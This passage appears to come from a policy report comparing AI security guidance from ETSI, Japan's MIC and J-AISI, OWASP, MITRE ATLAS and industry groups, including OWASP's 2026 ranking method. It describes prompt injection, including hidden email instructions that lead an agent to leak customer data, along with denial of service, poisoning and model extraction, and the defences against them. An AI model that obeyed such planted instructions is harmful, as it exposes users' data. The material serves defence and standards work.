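3. If there are no technical comments and the vote succeeds, ETSI publishes the standard.
4. If there are technical comments, the committee meets to consider them, and a revised draft can go to a second vote lasting 60 days.

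Each country has one vote, even if more than one organisation represents it, according to ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023). The votes carry different weights, which ETSI's General Assembly agrees. A draft passes if the countries in favour have at least 71% of the combined weight of the countries that vote.

The vote on EN 304 223 opened on 8 September 2025 and closed on 8 December, and ETSI adopted the standard the same day. The document's history shows no second vote, which under the ETSI procedure suggests that no national body sent in technical comments. IoT Insider carried ETSI's announcement that the standard had been "extensively reviewed", but the provisions did not change during the vote. The national bodies may have been satisfied with the text, or few of them may have looked at it closely.

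This route benefited the UK because BSI could vote on the standard, which ETSI's own members had proposed. If the EU had requested it, only national bodies from the European Economic Area could have voted, which would have excluded BSI. However, a standard that ETSI's members propose is not automatically a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. ANSI and JISC have no vote by either route, so the "global standard" that DSIT wanted has formal approval only from European bodies.

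### Where OWASP and MITRE come in

The community's clearest contribution is the implementation guide, which OWASP co-lead John Sotiropoulos wrote for DSIT. DSIT submitted it to ETSI with the Code, and the guide became the basis of TR 104 128, a technical report that ETSI published in May 2025.

For each provision, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes the related threats, suggests measures and lists further reading. It applies the measures to four scenarios: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detection system, a company that sells access to its own large language model, and a small organisation that develops an open-access model.

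The first provision, for example, requires organisations to include AI in their cybersecurity training and keep the content up to date. For the chatbot, the guide suggests training based on national guidelines and the OWASP Top 10. For fraud detection, it suggests the OWASP AI Exchange instead, because the likely attacks include data poisoning and model theft. For threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), it refers the chatbot's developers to the Top 10 and the fraud team to MITRE ATLAS and the AI Exchange.

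The guide therefore fills the gap in the standard. It defines prompt injection and names it as a common threat. It refers readers to the AI Exchange, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy for complete lists of attacks. This is close to the usual account of how governments and volunteers divide the work.

OWASP accounts for 19 of the guide's 151 references, including an invitation to its Slack workspace. An author who helps lead an OWASP project had an obvious reason to think well of OWASP's work. But officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version before it went to ETSI, and the guide cites the NCSC more often than OWASP. The guide also contains no requirements, so nobody has to use an OWASP document, and organisations may meet the provisions in other ways.

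In the standard itself, the community appears only in the references. Most principles begin with a list of relevant sources.

| Source | Principles that cite it | Version cited |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 10 (1–9 and 12) | Undated |
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | 7 (2, 3 and 5–9) | 2023 |
| World Economic Forum and IBM framework | 7 (1–3, 6, 8, 9 and 12) | 2024 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 5 (1–4 and 6) | Undated |
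| NIST, three documents | 2 (1 and 3) | 2022 and 2023 |

OWASP is the most frequently cited source, ahead of the guidelines the Code grew from. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because sources are listed for each principle as a whole, not for individual provisions. Principle 2, for example, has twelve sources and nine provisions, and nothing shows which source informed which provision, or whether a given source informed any. The guide provides better evidence, because the OWASP material appears next to the specific measure it supports.

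All 25 references in EN 304 223 are informative rather than normative, so a company can conform to the standard without reading the AI Exchange. In the April 2025 specification, ETSI had listed 21 of these sources as normative, including the AI Exchange and ATLAS, and described them as "necessary for the application of the present document". That wording, read literally, would have required companies to follow a website that volunteers can edit, a quick guide from Google and a draft from NIST.

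ETSI had moved all 21 to the informative list by September, when the draft European standard went to the vote. It treated ISO/IEC 27001, a formal standard on managing information security, the same way as the OWASP and Google material, so the change seems to correct a mistake rather than pass judgement on community work. A reader who has only the April specification could overestimate OWASP's formal authority.

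### How the references age

Under ETSI's rules, a reference with a date or version number means only that version, and a reference with neither means the latest version. The standard cites the AI Exchange and ATLAS without dates or version numbers, so updates to them apply without any change to the standard.

Some of the standard's NIST references were out of date when it came out in December 2025. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST had published a new edition earlier that year. It also cites both the second draft of the AI RMF, from 2022, and the final version that replaced it in 2023. Both versions were already in the Code's list of sources in January 2025. The ETSI committee removed Microsoft and Deloitte from that list but didn't update the NIST entries.

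Principle 11, on security updates, has only one reference, which is even older. It is 2020 guidance on auditing AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the standard links to a consultation draft.

The references are informative, so their age does not change what organisations must do to conform, and organisations can use NIST's current taxonomy instead. But a reader who trusts the list may prepare only for the attacks that NIST knew about in 2023. ETSI could reduce this risk by citing the taxonomy without a date, as it does with the AI Exchange. The standard would then cite versions that its voters had never approved, but this matters little because readers are free to ignore the source.

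### National adoption, testing and the UK's own Code

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard or endorse it in some other way, and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI set the deadline by allowing three months after publication for announcing the standard and another six for adopting it, according to the draft that went to the vote, available from iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

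Some bodies needed far less time. Estonia's adoption took effect on 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Slovenia published its version on 6 January 2026. It is in English and has the same 16 pages as ETSI's.

The deadline applied to standards bodies, so companies had no new legal duty on 1 October. The ETSI rules also stop national bodies from publishing new standards that are inconsistent with a European one. A text that began as voluntary British advice now limits what standards bodies in other countries can publish on the subject. Ministries and cyber agencies can still issue their own guidance.

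An organisation that wants to prove it meets the standard needs an agreed way of testing, which TR 104 128 does not cover. That is the subject of TS 104 216, a separate document on conformity assessment, which ETSI describes as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. TS 104 216 was still in development on 16 January 2026, according to a techUK notice on Wired-Gov, so ETSI had published the requirements before the method for checking them.

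An assessor can easily check whether a company has an inventory of its models. Deciding whether a system has been designed to "withstand" adversarial attacks is much harder, because no current language model resists all of them. The method will need to include a common test for such requirements, or two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

The UK has been slow to update its own Code. When DSIT published the Code, it promised to update both the Code and the guide to match the ETSI versions. The techUK notice said in January 2026 that the Code would "soon be updated". In May, the government's page for the Code still showed no change since 31 January 2025.

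For now the delay does little harm, because the provisions are the same in substance. A British company that follows the Code already does most of what the standard requires, though it will have to match the Code's provision numbers to the standard's if a European customer asks about them. The delay would matter more if ETSI revised the standard and the Code stayed the same. Some respondents to the 2024 consultation asked for regular reviews of the Code, and others for a permanent way to consult industry. The government said it would explore how best to involve industry in future updates, but since the break-up of DSIT it has been unclear who is responsible for this.

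## How Japan writes its AI security guidelines

Japan spreads its AI security guidance over several documents that refer to one another. The AI Guidelines for Business set out general duties, guides from J-AISI explain how to test a system, and technical guidelines from MIC, the communications ministry, describe specific defences. MIC developed its guidelines between September 2025 and March 2026. It borrowed ideas from NIST, OWASP and others without adopting any of their documents whole, and it let each organisation decide which measures to apply.

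### How the documents fit together

| Document | Author | Audience | Scope | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guidelines for Business | MIC and METI | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in their work, including public bodies | AI systems in general | 1.1 |
| Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | J-AISI | Developers and providers | Evaluating systems built on language models, including those that handle images | 1.10 |
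| Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety | J-AISI | Developers and providers | Testing the same systems by attacking them | 1.10 |
| Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems | J-AISI | People planning defences | Attacks specific to AI | March 2025 |
| Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI | MIC | Developers and providers | Mainly language models and systems that contain them | March 2026 |

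The version numbers are the ones that MIC cited in March 2026.

Japan's guidance starts with the AI Guidelines for Business, which contain ten guiding principles for developers, providers and users, according to the lawyer Izumi Hayashi in *生成AIのセキュリティをめぐる議論の現在* (2026). Security is one of the ten, and an annex outlines how to achieve it. MIC's *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), the technical guidelines in the last row of the table, provides the detail for language models. A company can then assess its system with J-AISI's evaluation guide and use the red-teaming guide to check whether the defences work. The Digital Agency has separate rules for ministries that buy generative AI, and MIC suggests that officials read its guidelines alongside those rules.

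MIC takes its definitions of developer and provider from the AI Guidelines for Business. Broadly, developers build AI models and systems, and providers put them into services for other people. A shop whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's model would mainly be a provider. MIC wrote no guidance for customers like the shop's, although a consumer group asked it to cover what customers should be told.

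How the documents relate can confuse even people who follow the subject. One member of the public asked MIC for a diagram because its table did not make the relationships clear. MIC replied that a diagram was not necessarily a good way to show them.

### A fixed deadline

In June 2025 the Cabinet gave MIC until March 2026, the end of the fiscal year, to publish guidelines on security and generative AI. An AI Security Subcommittee began work under the ministry's cybersecurity task force in September and delivered a draft in December. MIC took public comments on the draft from 26 December to 29 January and published the final version on 27 March, in Japanese only, according to its *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026).

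MIC met its deadline, while NIST has missed two targets for its overlays. This is partly because MIC took on less. It left out AI agents, because the technology was changing too fast to settle on specific threats and defences, and concentrated on two attacks.

### What MIC means by security

MIC defines "ensuring security" as a state without leaks of confidential information through unauthorised manipulation, and without unintended changes to AI systems or stoppages. The wording comes from J-AISI's evaluation guide and closely matches the three traditional aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

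J-AISI treats security as one part of AI safety, along with fairness, privacy and transparency, which is why a safety institute publishes guides to attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange instead distinguishes threats to AI from threats by AI. MIC points out that training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safety measure that also improves security, though an attacker will try subtler prompts than an ordinary user would.

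In the consultation, MIC used its definition mainly to exclude subjects. It cited the definition in more than a dozen replies, including to people worried about disinformation, copyright and job losses. The consultancy PwC had proposed version control, change reviews and a way to undo changes for system prompts (a provider's standing instructions to a model) and for the filters around the model. MIC replied by repeating its definition, which is hard to justify because the definition includes unintended changes to AI systems.

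### Why prompt injection and denial of service

MIC concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service because an attacker can generally carry out either just by entering prompts, which makes them relatively likely. In a denial-of-service attack on a language model, the prompts need so much processing that the system slows down, stops or becomes too expensive to run. MIC gives much less space to data poisoning, tampered models and model extraction (copying a model by querying it repeatedly), because these need preparation or persistent access.

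Risk assessments usually consider impact as well as likelihood, and MIC itself quotes NIST's SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide that defines risk as a function of both. Four organisations asked for a clearer or more systematic basis for MIC's choice of attacks, and two of them pointed out that J-AISI's guide to known attacks covers a wider range. MIC replied that the two attacks it chose would also have a large impact, but did not add this to the final guidelines.

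Ease of typing also does not explain why MIC included indirect prompt injection. Planting instructions in a web page or email is more like tampering with data than typing a prompt. MIC was still right to include the attack, since many chatbots read outside material.

### What developers and providers are advised to do

MIC matches six kinds of measure to the attacks.

| Measure | For | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Denial of service |
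|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to follow safety standards and rank instructions | Developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put security rules in the system prompt | Providers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check users' prompts | Providers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check outside data that the model reads | Providers | | Yes | |
| Check the model's outputs | Providers | Yes | Yes | |
| Limit permissions | Providers | Yes | Yes | |

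The table has only one row for developers, which covers two kinds of training. One trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other trains it to follow the system prompt over conflicting instructions from a user or a retrieved document. Providers that use someone else's model usually cannot train it this way, so they put their measures around the model instead.

The details are in MIC's annex to the guidelines (2026). Suppose a company has an internal chatbot that searches staff documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The company can tag each document with the departments and ranks allowed to see it, and check the tags against the identity of the person asking. If an employee without access to personnel files tricks the model into looking for them, the search won't return them.

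Permissions matter even more when a model can give commands to other systems. In one of MIC's examples, a user asks a chatbot to delete every file on a computer, and the model writes the command. The command works if the software connecting the model to the computer has administrator rights, but fails if that software has only the rights it needs for its job.

MIC also gives sample rules for system prompts and for a second model that screens the first model's inputs and outputs, which is more implementation detail than most government documents on AI security provide. MIC warns that the second model can make mistakes and slow the service down, so it recommends combining it with a simple list of forbidden words.

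The table is less reliable as a checklist, because a provider who worked only from it would miss two of the simplest defences against denial of service, one of the two main attacks. MIC's annex recommends limiting the length of outputs, but the table leaves that cell blank. MIC notes that an empty cell does not mean that no defence exists. The table also omits rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send. MIC puts them in a separate list of basic measures, along with audit logs and control of developers' access.

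The measures are voluntary but could matter in a legal dispute. One condition for protecting a trade secret under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act is that its owner has managed it as a secret. MIC considers that a company can still meet this condition after an AI system leaks the data, if the system had the recommended defences and managed the data properly. Toshiba asked whether this made the measures compulsory for anyone who wants the protection. MIC said it did not, and that applying them is only one factor in a company's favour.

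### J-AISI's red-teaming guide

MIC recommends red teaming to find threats and check defences, but leaves the method to J-AISI. J-AISI's guide has 15 steps, from setting up a team, through planning and carrying out attacks, to reporting the results and following up on the fixes. J-AISI revised the guide in March 2025, drawing on a test of a real RAG system. For its own example of an internal chatbot, MIC refers readers to the guide because it covers a similar case.

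The guide uses a checklist from the volunteer community OWASP and SP 800-115, a general guide to security testing that the US agency NIST published in 2008. SP 800-115 long predates today's language models, so it is more useful for organising a test than for choosing the attacks. The guide also includes a RAG test that draws on Japanese experience.

Japan is also building its own test material. J-AISI has an evaluation tool that includes security data, and the National Institute of Informatics (NII) publishes the AnswerCarefully dataset. NII also ran an online game, Ailbreak, in which players tried to attack a language model. The game collected about 58,000 attempts, of which 8,911 succeeded.

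MIC's guidelines list only tools and datasets from Japanese public bodies. The network equipment company Cisco asked MIC to instead describe what a good tool should do, such as simulating attacks from a standard catalogue like MITRE ATLAS. Fujitsu suggested listing open-source tools from OWASP and security companies in the annex. MIC turned down both requests, saying it had chosen the main public tools discussed in the subcommittee. A multinational company can use its usual tests in Japan, but the guidelines will not help it compare those tests with J-AISI's.

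### Where the foreign material went

The fullest account of foreign guidance is in the AI Security Subcommittee's December report (2025), not in MIC's final guidelines. An appendix describes the purpose, readers and main contents of four documents: NIST's AI RMF, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, the NCSC's guidelines for secure AI development, and an OWASP guide to threats against agents. It does not match any of them to MIC's measures. It presents the NCSC guidelines as a foreign development and does not mention that Japan signed them in 2023.

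MIC left this appendix out of the final guidelines and their annex. The remaining references to outside sources are mostly in footnotes and the glossary. MIC quotes NIST on the meaning of risk and the OWASP Top 10 on jailbreaking, which OWASP treats as a form of prompt injection. The glossary defines an AI agent using a provisional translation from OWASP, although agents are outside the guidelines' scope. Neither the guidelines nor the annex mentions the NCSC.

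The origin of the measures is also harder to trace in the final version. The subcommittee said it had consulted the OWASP Top 10 and other literature, and gave some of its sources in footnotes. For individual measures, it mostly cited technology companies, including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and NTT, and university research papers. For example, it cited OpenAI for the idea of ranking instructions. OWASP seems to have influenced the general picture of the risks more than the choice of measures.

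MIC removed these footnotes from its annex and refers readers to the subcommittee's earlier report for the literature. This shortens the annex, but engineers have to find that report to learn how well a measure works. When Toshiba asked for the expected benefits, side effects and evidence for each measure, MIC gave it a similar referral.

### What the consultation changed

MIC received 52 submissions, 14 from organisations and 38 from individuals. It divided them into 134 comments and published replies to all but one, which the commenter did not want made public. Fourteen comments led to changes, mostly footnotes or small corrections.

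Many of the individuals raised concerns outside the usual scope of cybersecurity. At least sixteen comments objected to the passage on data poisoning or to AI companies' use of data without permission. Several came from artists who use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to stop AI models from learning from their pictures, and feared the guidelines would label them attackers. MIC replied that it was describing attacks in general, not deciding whether any particular act counted as one.

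The organisations were not fully independent of one another either. Rakuten and the Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, used almost the same words on three points, including the choice of threats and differences between the names MIC and J-AISI use for attacks.

MIC received texts by OWASP, MITRE, standards bodies and foreign governments through companies, several of them the Japanese arms of international firms. None of the bodies that wrote these texts was among the 14 organisations.

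| Who asked | Request | Source cited | MIC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | State how the guidelines align with international frameworks | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 | No change |
| Cisco | Cover more supply-chain threats | MITRE ATLAS, Cisco's own framework | No change; existing entries cover them |
| AWS | Set outcomes and leave the methods to companies | NIST AI RMF, EU AI Act | No change |
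| PwC | Make human error a main threat | OWASP AI Exchange, AI Guidelines for Business | Added a footnote |
| PwC | Reconsider environment variables as a place for secrets | OWASP Cheat Sheet Series | Changed the order and added a warning |
| Fujitsu | List OWASP as a source on new threats | OWASP's work in general | Added OWASP |

Cisco worried that a purely Japanese standard would raise costs for companies that work in many countries. MIC answered that it was only presenting general examples of measures, not demanding a standard of Japan's own. This addresses Cisco's worry about costs but not its request. The final guidelines mention neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 27090, and J-AISI's existing crosswalk with NIST covers a different document, the AI Guidelines for Business, so Cisco's staff will have to do the comparison themselves.

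PwC noticed that MIC quoted J-AISI on misconfiguration through human error but then listed only deliberate attacks. It wanted MIC to include human error among the main threats and referred it to the AI Exchange's page on threats during development. MIC added one sentence in a footnote saying that threats from such mistakes also need attention. The footnote does not name OWASP, and its wording is close to J-AISI's. The AI Exchange may have helped PwC make its case, but the footnote is weak evidence that OWASP's content entered the guidelines.

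PwC's other request is much better evidence. The draft's list of ways to keep passwords and keys out of a system prompt began with environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system it runs on. PwC quoted OWASP's warning that other processes can generally read these variables and that they may end up in logs. OWASP advises against using them unless the alternatives are impossible. MIC moved key management systems, which store secrets separately, to the top of the list. It also added a warning that an attacker who breaks into the AI system could steal environment variables.

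Even here, OWASP's advice became softer in MIC's annex, where a key management system is "desirable" depending on the purpose of the AI system, and environment variables are still listed. A small company could reasonably conclude that environment variables are good enough, which is not what OWASP recommends.

### Easy to combine, hard to check

MIC's approach makes its guidelines easy to use alongside others. A company that already works with the OWASP Top 10 will recognise most of the ideas and is unlikely to find a conflict, because the guidelines impose no requirements. The security company Palo Alto Networks praised the draft for drawing on OWASP and MITRE. However, it has a commercial interest in agreement on their lists, because it measures its own products against them.

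The drawback is that the guidelines rarely settle a question. The Japan Association of New Economy asked whether an advertising agency that holds confidential data from several clients can just tag the data, or should store each client's data separately. MIC said the answer depends on the system's purpose and the conditions of the service. The association and Rakuten also wanted MIC to call checks on training data "indispensable", but MIC kept its statement that they can be important in some cases.

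MIC also left the status of the guidelines unclear. One person asked whether they were optional advice, a de facto standard or a first step towards regulation. MIC repeated that they offer examples organisations can choose from, and that they do not set out who is responsible for a threat. It gave AWS the same answer when AWS asked for a model of how developers, providers and users should share responsibility. If a chatbot leaks data, its provider and the model's developer can each point to measures the other could have taken.

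The European standard EN 304 223 has numbered requirements for named groups but little detail on particular attacks. MIC explains prompt injection at length and shows what to do about it, but sets no pass-or-fail requirements for an assessor to check. A buyer would find the European standard easier to write into a contract, though an engineer would learn more from MIC. MIC is a Japanese ministry that has produced its own list of threats and fixes, which doesn't fit the usual account of how governments and volunteers divide the work.

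Some of the vagueness is reasonable. A hospital and an advertising agency need different defences, and MIC expects threats to keep changing. It plans to add to the guidelines when necessary, though it has not set a schedule for reviews. But the need for flexibility hardly explains the missing links to other frameworks. MIC could have numbered its measures and put OWASP's identifiers beside the threats, such as LLM01 for prompt injection and LLM10 ("unbounded consumption") for denial of service, without making anything compulsory. That would have given Cisco much of what it asked for.

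## How OWASP, MITRE and industry groups write theirs

In August 2026, OWASP reordered its Top 10 for LLM Applications and moved unbounded consumption from LLM10 to LLM06. If MIC had included OWASP's identifiers in its March 2026 guidelines, one of them would have been out of date about four months later. OWASP's other main AI text, the AI Exchange, is not ranked, and its volunteers edit it continuously. People often confuse the two projects because they share OWASP's name and cover many of the same attacks.

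### Two OWASP projects

The AI Exchange is one long guide to threats and controls. The GenAI Security Project publishes separate documents, of which the Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best known.

| | AI Exchange | GenAI Security Project |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | One online guide | Top 10 for LLM Applications, plus other lists and guides |
| Contributors | Anyone, through GitHub, Slack or a message to the leaders | Hundreds of practitioners and researchers, many from security companies |
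| Who decides | A leadership team of three | For the order of the Top 10, a practitioner vote and incident data |
| Changes | Continuous | Top 10 editions in 2023, November 2024 and August 2026 |
| Licence | CC0: reuse without conditions | CC BY-SA 4.0 for the 2025 Top 10: credit the source and share adaptations under the same licence |

The last cell gives the licence that AI for Orgs, a website on using AI in organisations, lists for the 2025 edition. Under the two licences, an ISO standards committee can paste in a paragraph from the AI Exchange but would have to reword one from the Top 10, because ISO sells its standards and keeps the copyright.

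### How the AI Exchange grows

OWASP's *AI Exchange* is 383 pages long. Its main parts cover general controls, attacks through a system's inputs, attacks during development, conventional attacks on a running system, testing, and privacy. The charter calls for a single coherent publication and allows separate ones only if they are needed.

According to OWASP's *Connect with us* page, the consultancy Software Improvement Group donated the guide's first framework of threats and controls. The company's Chief AI Officer, Rob van der Veer, founded the Exchange and now leads it with Aruneesh Salhotra of Zenjin AI and Behnaz Karimi of Accenture. Van der Veer also sits on the ISO and European committees that write AI security standards.

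Anyone can propose a change by editing a page on GitHub or sending an idea to the leaders. People who want to contribute regularly can apply to join the authors, who have some of their discussions about the text in a closed Slack channel.

Many contributions are small and practical. Chatbots often send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and a filter that checks each piece separately can miss a password split across two. OWASP credits Ninad Phalak, a contributor in the United States, with adding advice on this problem. It lists 83 contributors from 25 countries, with employers that include IBM, BNP Paribas, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, a range of experience that few ministries could assemble on their own staff.

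OWASP asks contributors to follow the project's roadmap, avoid advertising, disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite, and label significant help from AI. It also wants the text to be clear to people who are not AI security experts. The rules barely cover disagreements between experts about a threat. The project's three leaders presumably settle these, much as NIST staff decide what to do with comments on their drafts. A contributor who disagrees with the decision can copy the whole guide and publish a different version, because the licence permits it.

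### How OWASP ranked the 2026 Top 10

Each entry in the Top 10 explains a risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests defences. For the first two editions, OWASP ordered the entries by practitioners' judgement alone. For the third, it added evidence of what had gone wrong in real systems:

1. Hundreds of practitioners gave their views on which risks matter most.
2. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.
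3. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) read the records and found 6,639, or 86%, with enough detail to assign to a risk.
4. The project combined the two, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" in its announcement of the list. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 and sits on the project's board, gave the exact figures in an interview with the security company ReversingLabs. Invicti, another security company, gives the same figures and weights in its analysis, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

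The project's leaders kept most of the weight on the vote so that one noisy year of data would not override practitioners' judgement. They said the data's quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry when belief and evidence are far apart, but not enough to rewrite the list.

Suppose four risks each get two scores out of 100, one from the vote and one from the incidents.

| Invented risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score | Place by vote | Final place |
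|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 67.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 57.5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 50 | 90 | 60 | 4 | 3 |

D's combined score is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 = 60. Its many incidents lift it above C, which drops a place although nothing about C has changed. A stays first despite having hardly any incidents. If the vote and the incidents had equal weight, D would come first and A last, so the order depends heavily on the choice of weights, which cannot be derived from the data.

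The real list changed more than this.

| 2026 place | Risk | What it covers | 2025 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text that changes how the model behaves | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or passwords | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the system needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, datasets or software from outside | 3 |
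| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with what the model learns from | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that exhaust computing power or money | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong answers that people or programs act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other material that users are not meant to see | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search systems that supply documents to a model | 8 |
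| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checks | 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose furthest. Attackers can now trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Invicti reports that a cap on the number of requests is no longer sufficient under the new edition, which also recommends spending limits and automatic cut-offs for agents. MIC's list of basic measures, published in March, includes the cap on requests.

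The reordering affects documents that cite the list by number. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile cites LLM03 for supply chains, which was correct in December 2025, but in the current edition LLM03 is excessive agency. Citations need to include the year, as in "LLM03:2025", to stay clear when the list changes.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagree

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. On this account, the risk is as large as ever despite the low count.

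The explanation is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because a risk that people overrate would also produce few incidents. A better test would compare well-defended systems with poorly defended ones. The way incidents are classified could also make prompt injection look rarer than it is, regardless of how well systems are defended. If an attacker uses prompt injection to steal customer records, a classifier that must choose one category might file the incident under sensitive information disclosure.

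OWASP also cannot have reached its order by simply averaging the places. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry for which the vote and the incident data fully matched. If that means it came second in both, its weighted average is 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data, so its average is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which would have ranked it below sensitive information disclosure. Either OWASP used scores that reflect how far apart the risks were, as in the invented example, or it allowed for the defences. An organisation that relies on the exact order should find out which method OWASP used.

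Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. It was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it ended up seventh. OWASP concludes that practitioners underestimate it, since a model's wrong answer can now trigger an action in another system as well as mislead a reader. But part of the gap may come from the choice of sources. A database of harms caused by AI will contain many wrong answers, most of which involve no attacker. The AI Exchange calls these threats by AI. The Top 10 already covers more than AI security in the strict sense, and the new data probably broadens it slightly.

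The case for moving excessive agency up to third is stronger, because both practitioners' views and actual incidents support it. But Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency also restricts its ability to find and repair its own weaknesses. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly. That might suit a system whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but it is poor advice for an agent that can pay out money, because the damage is done before anyone detects it.

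The ranking matters less than the advice shared by all ten entries, which is to assume that someone will fool the model and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Wilson said that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, a database attack that careful programming largely prevents. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, Eric (2026) reviewed the defences for every entry and counted six that rely on limiting permissions, checking authorisation outside the model, or validating its output before other software uses it. A developer who did those things well would be reasonably protected however the list was ordered.

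### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has four kinds of entry, and MITRE doesn't rank them or put them to a vote. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. A technique is a way of achieving that, and each has an identifier, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection. A mitigation is a defence, linked to the techniques it helps against. A case study describes one attack step by step and labels each step with its tactic and technique.

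Suppose someone sends the shop's AI agent an email with hidden instructions, and the agent replies with another customer's address. A case study would record the email as prompt injection and the reply as a way of taking data out. Someone defending a different system could then look up the mitigations for each step, and might find the second step easier to block than the first.

Outsiders can propose case studies and techniques for ATLAS, but MITRE's staff decide what to include. They look for evidence from real attacks or realistic demonstrations by researchers, so a purely theoretical attack is less likely to get in than it was in the early editions of the Top 10. This makes ATLAS the better source on how attacks happen. It is of little help in deciding which attacks to worry about first, because a technique that one research team has demonstrated once gets the same kind of entry as one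 that criminals use every week.

### Controls and industry papers

The Cloud Security Alliance starts with defenses. Its AI Controls Matrix extends the controls it already published for cloud computing. Volunteer working groups drafted the matrix, and it went through a round of public review. The first version, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The matrix divides responsibility among the companies involved, including the cloud provider, the model provider and the business that builds an application on the model. Customers can use a companion questionnaire to ask suppliers whether they have each control in place.

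That makes the matrix more useful than the Top 10 for buying AI, since a buyer can put its questions directly to a seller. But a small company can read the Top 10 in an afternoon, while answering the matrix's questions on 243 controls may take weeks.

CoSAI has four workstreams: the AI supply chain, preparing defenders for AI-related changes in cybersecurity, governing AI security risks, and secure design for agents. Sponsor companies provide most of the inputs, as staff time and material they have already developed, but anyone can contribute through GitHub. The workstreams produce papers, frameworks and some technical tools. A governing board of sponsors' representatives oversees the project, and a technical steering committee coordinates the workstreams.

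CoSAI gives companies more direct control than the other community bodies here. This helps with measures like signing model files (attaching a digital proof of who made them), which works only if the large developers adopt it. A company is more likely to adopt a method that its own engineers helped design. But company control also gives CoSAI less reason to recommend anything its sponsors would find expensive.

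### Speed and upkeep

Communities publish guidance on new subjects faster than governments do. OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 people, while NIST still has no draft overlay for agents. Contributors to the AI Exchange can also update its guidance in response to a single event. One added an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as an example in the advice on isolating agents.

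OWASP updates the Top 10 for LLM Applications more slowly than the list's reputation suggests. Almost 21 months passed between the second and third editions, whereas ETSI took eleven months to turn the UK code from a government publication into a European standard. This is partly because ETSI hardly changed the text, while OWASP had thousands of incidents to sort. But a company that relied on the Top 10 for early warning would have been using a 2024 ranking for most of 2026.

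The wait for a new edition matters more because the changes can be large. According to an anonymous online guide, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, only three categories stayed the same between the 2023 and 2025 editions.

Volunteers also seem to prefer writing new material to maintaining what exists. On 5 August 2026, Eric found that the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new Top 10 was already available elsewhere on the site. A week later the page had not changed, but the publication date in the document itself had gone from 4 August to "to be determined". The AI Exchange has similar inconsistencies. OWASP still lists the guide as 200 pages long on one part of the site and 383 on another, and the charter's roadmap lists releases 0.9 and 1.0 as upcoming, although standards committees have been drawing on the guide for some time.

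These faults are small, and anyone could report them. They matter more to formal users than to developers, because an auditor has to know which version of a text applied on a given date, and EN 304 223 cites the AI Exchange without a date.

The volunteers also spend some of their time on standards work. Of the 83 people on OWASP's published contributor list, 17 helped review the security standard for the EU AI Act in summer 2026, and 12 of those have no other contribution listed. The review evidently attracted new people, which is a good sign for capacity, but it is too early to know whether they will stay to maintain the guide.

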